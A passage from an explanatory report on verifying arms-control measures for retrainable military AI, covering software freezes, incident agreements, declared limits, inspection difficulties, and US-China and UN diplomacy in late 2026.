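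States could also agree to freeze the software closely tied to their nuclear forces, such as the programs that warn of an attack. The case for keeping retaliation rules stable also applies to the software that informs them. Existing commitments do not require this. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz cites the November 2024 agreement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, and suggests that states might also agree on human involvement in early warning. Neither measure would prevent the software from changing. A complete freeze would stop warning software from learning to recognise new missiles, so the parties would probably need to agree on dates for updates.

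A rival could use a cryptographic hash to check a freeze to a limited extent. The hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight produces a completely different code. A state could hand over the hash of its approved software without revealing the software. A year later, inspectors could have the hash recalculated from the installed file and compare the two. They would need to trust the computer doing the calculation, and a match would not rule out different software on computers they had not been shown.

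Horowitz also proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. The 1972 agreement set rules for American and Soviet ships and aircraft that met at sea, and required the two navies to meet every year to discuss what had gone wrong. The new agreement would create a similar forum on military systems that use machine learning, perhaps building on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea.

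This agreement seems the most practical of the proposals, because both sides witness an incident and can bring their own recordings. But they cannot verify the cause. A drone that swerved towards a ship may have malfunctioned, or its owner may have trained it to do so. Retraining makes the cause harder to establish, since the version involved may be gone before the two sides meet. The agreement would work better if each side had to preserve the software and its logs after any incident.

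The remaining proposal is for states to declare what their systems will never do. Sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which sets out shared norms. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a stronger recommendation from Simmons-Edler and co-authors, that states ban the use of autonomous weapons without human involvement.

A rival can disprove such a promise by recording a single violation, but it can never fully confirm that the promise is being kept. If it watches 300 flights near a border and no drone crosses, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one flight in 100 would cross. After an update, those flights are much weaker evidence, so the rival more or less has to start counting again. A promise is easier to keep through many updates if a short program outside the neural network enforces it, for example by blocking any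 attack beyond set coordinates. Engineers could then retrain the network every week without changing that program. The owner could also show the program to inspectors without revealing how the weapon fights, though the inspectors would still have to trust that the weapons in the field were running it.

### Why changing models are hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors have had something physical to measure. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two apart by measuring differences in the neutrons coming from their warheads. Experts from both sides could check these measurements against an objective standard.

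Counting missiles was feasible because a missile is large, expensive and slow to build. Two drones with different policies, however, may be physically identical. A recognition model with ten million weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 10 megabytes, and a technician can load it in seconds. A state could show inspectors a restrained version, install another later that day, and keep copies anywhere.

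Monitoring training would not help much either. Training a large commercial model takes a data centre, which outsiders can find, but Gavin and Bronz trained their net-carrying drones on one desktop computer in under six hours.

Even inspectors who could examine the model itself would struggle to predict what it will do. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for translating a network's workings into terms people can understand do not yet give evidence that experts would generally accept. Inspectors could test the model instead, but their tests would have the same gaps as the owner's, and they would have less time and might face an owner trying to mislead them.

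Openness also carries a risk that it did not carry with the SS-20, because measuring a warhead's neutrons did not help anyone shoot the missile down. A rival that obtains a working copy of a policy can train against it, as the attackers in Go did, and even answers to a long series of test questions could help it build an imitation. The more convincingly a state proves its restraint, the more it may weaken its own defence. If both sides trusted a neutral body to keep the software secret, that body could run the tests and report only whether the system passed. States could also limit inspection to parts that do little harm if exposed, such as a fixed program that restricts where a weapon may attack.

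Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, presented these difficulties in 2026 as a call for research. They argue that neither diplomats nor existing verification methods are ready for military AI, and that AI researchers should take a leading part in developing arms control for it. They also accept that the time for binding limits may not have come, since governments are still working out what they want from the technology, and they point to confidence-building measures as a tool for the meantime. Their main concern is large frontier models in military use. Small models on drones pose a harder version of the same problem, because they are easier to hide and faster to retrain. (The nuclear example they build on is itself in poor shape: New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.)

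### The diplomatic position in December 2026

After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue on AI between the US and Chinese governments and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel resembles part of what Horowitz proposes. Either government could use it to report that a drone had malfunctioned after an update, but the announcement did not require them to give notice of updates.

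The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

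Even a written rule that a person must approve each strike would not restrict retraining, because it would apply equally to every version of the software that recommends strikes. The same person may be using the same screen as last month, while the software's recommendations have changed.

On November 21, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

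The Geneva decision, as reported, does not mention retraining, but the experts could include it in their text. They could require states to retest and legally review a weapon after any update that changes how it selects targets, which would bring the text close to the existing provisions of Directive 3000.09 and the Red Cross guide. They would then have to define how large a change triggers these steps, which the directive does not specify.
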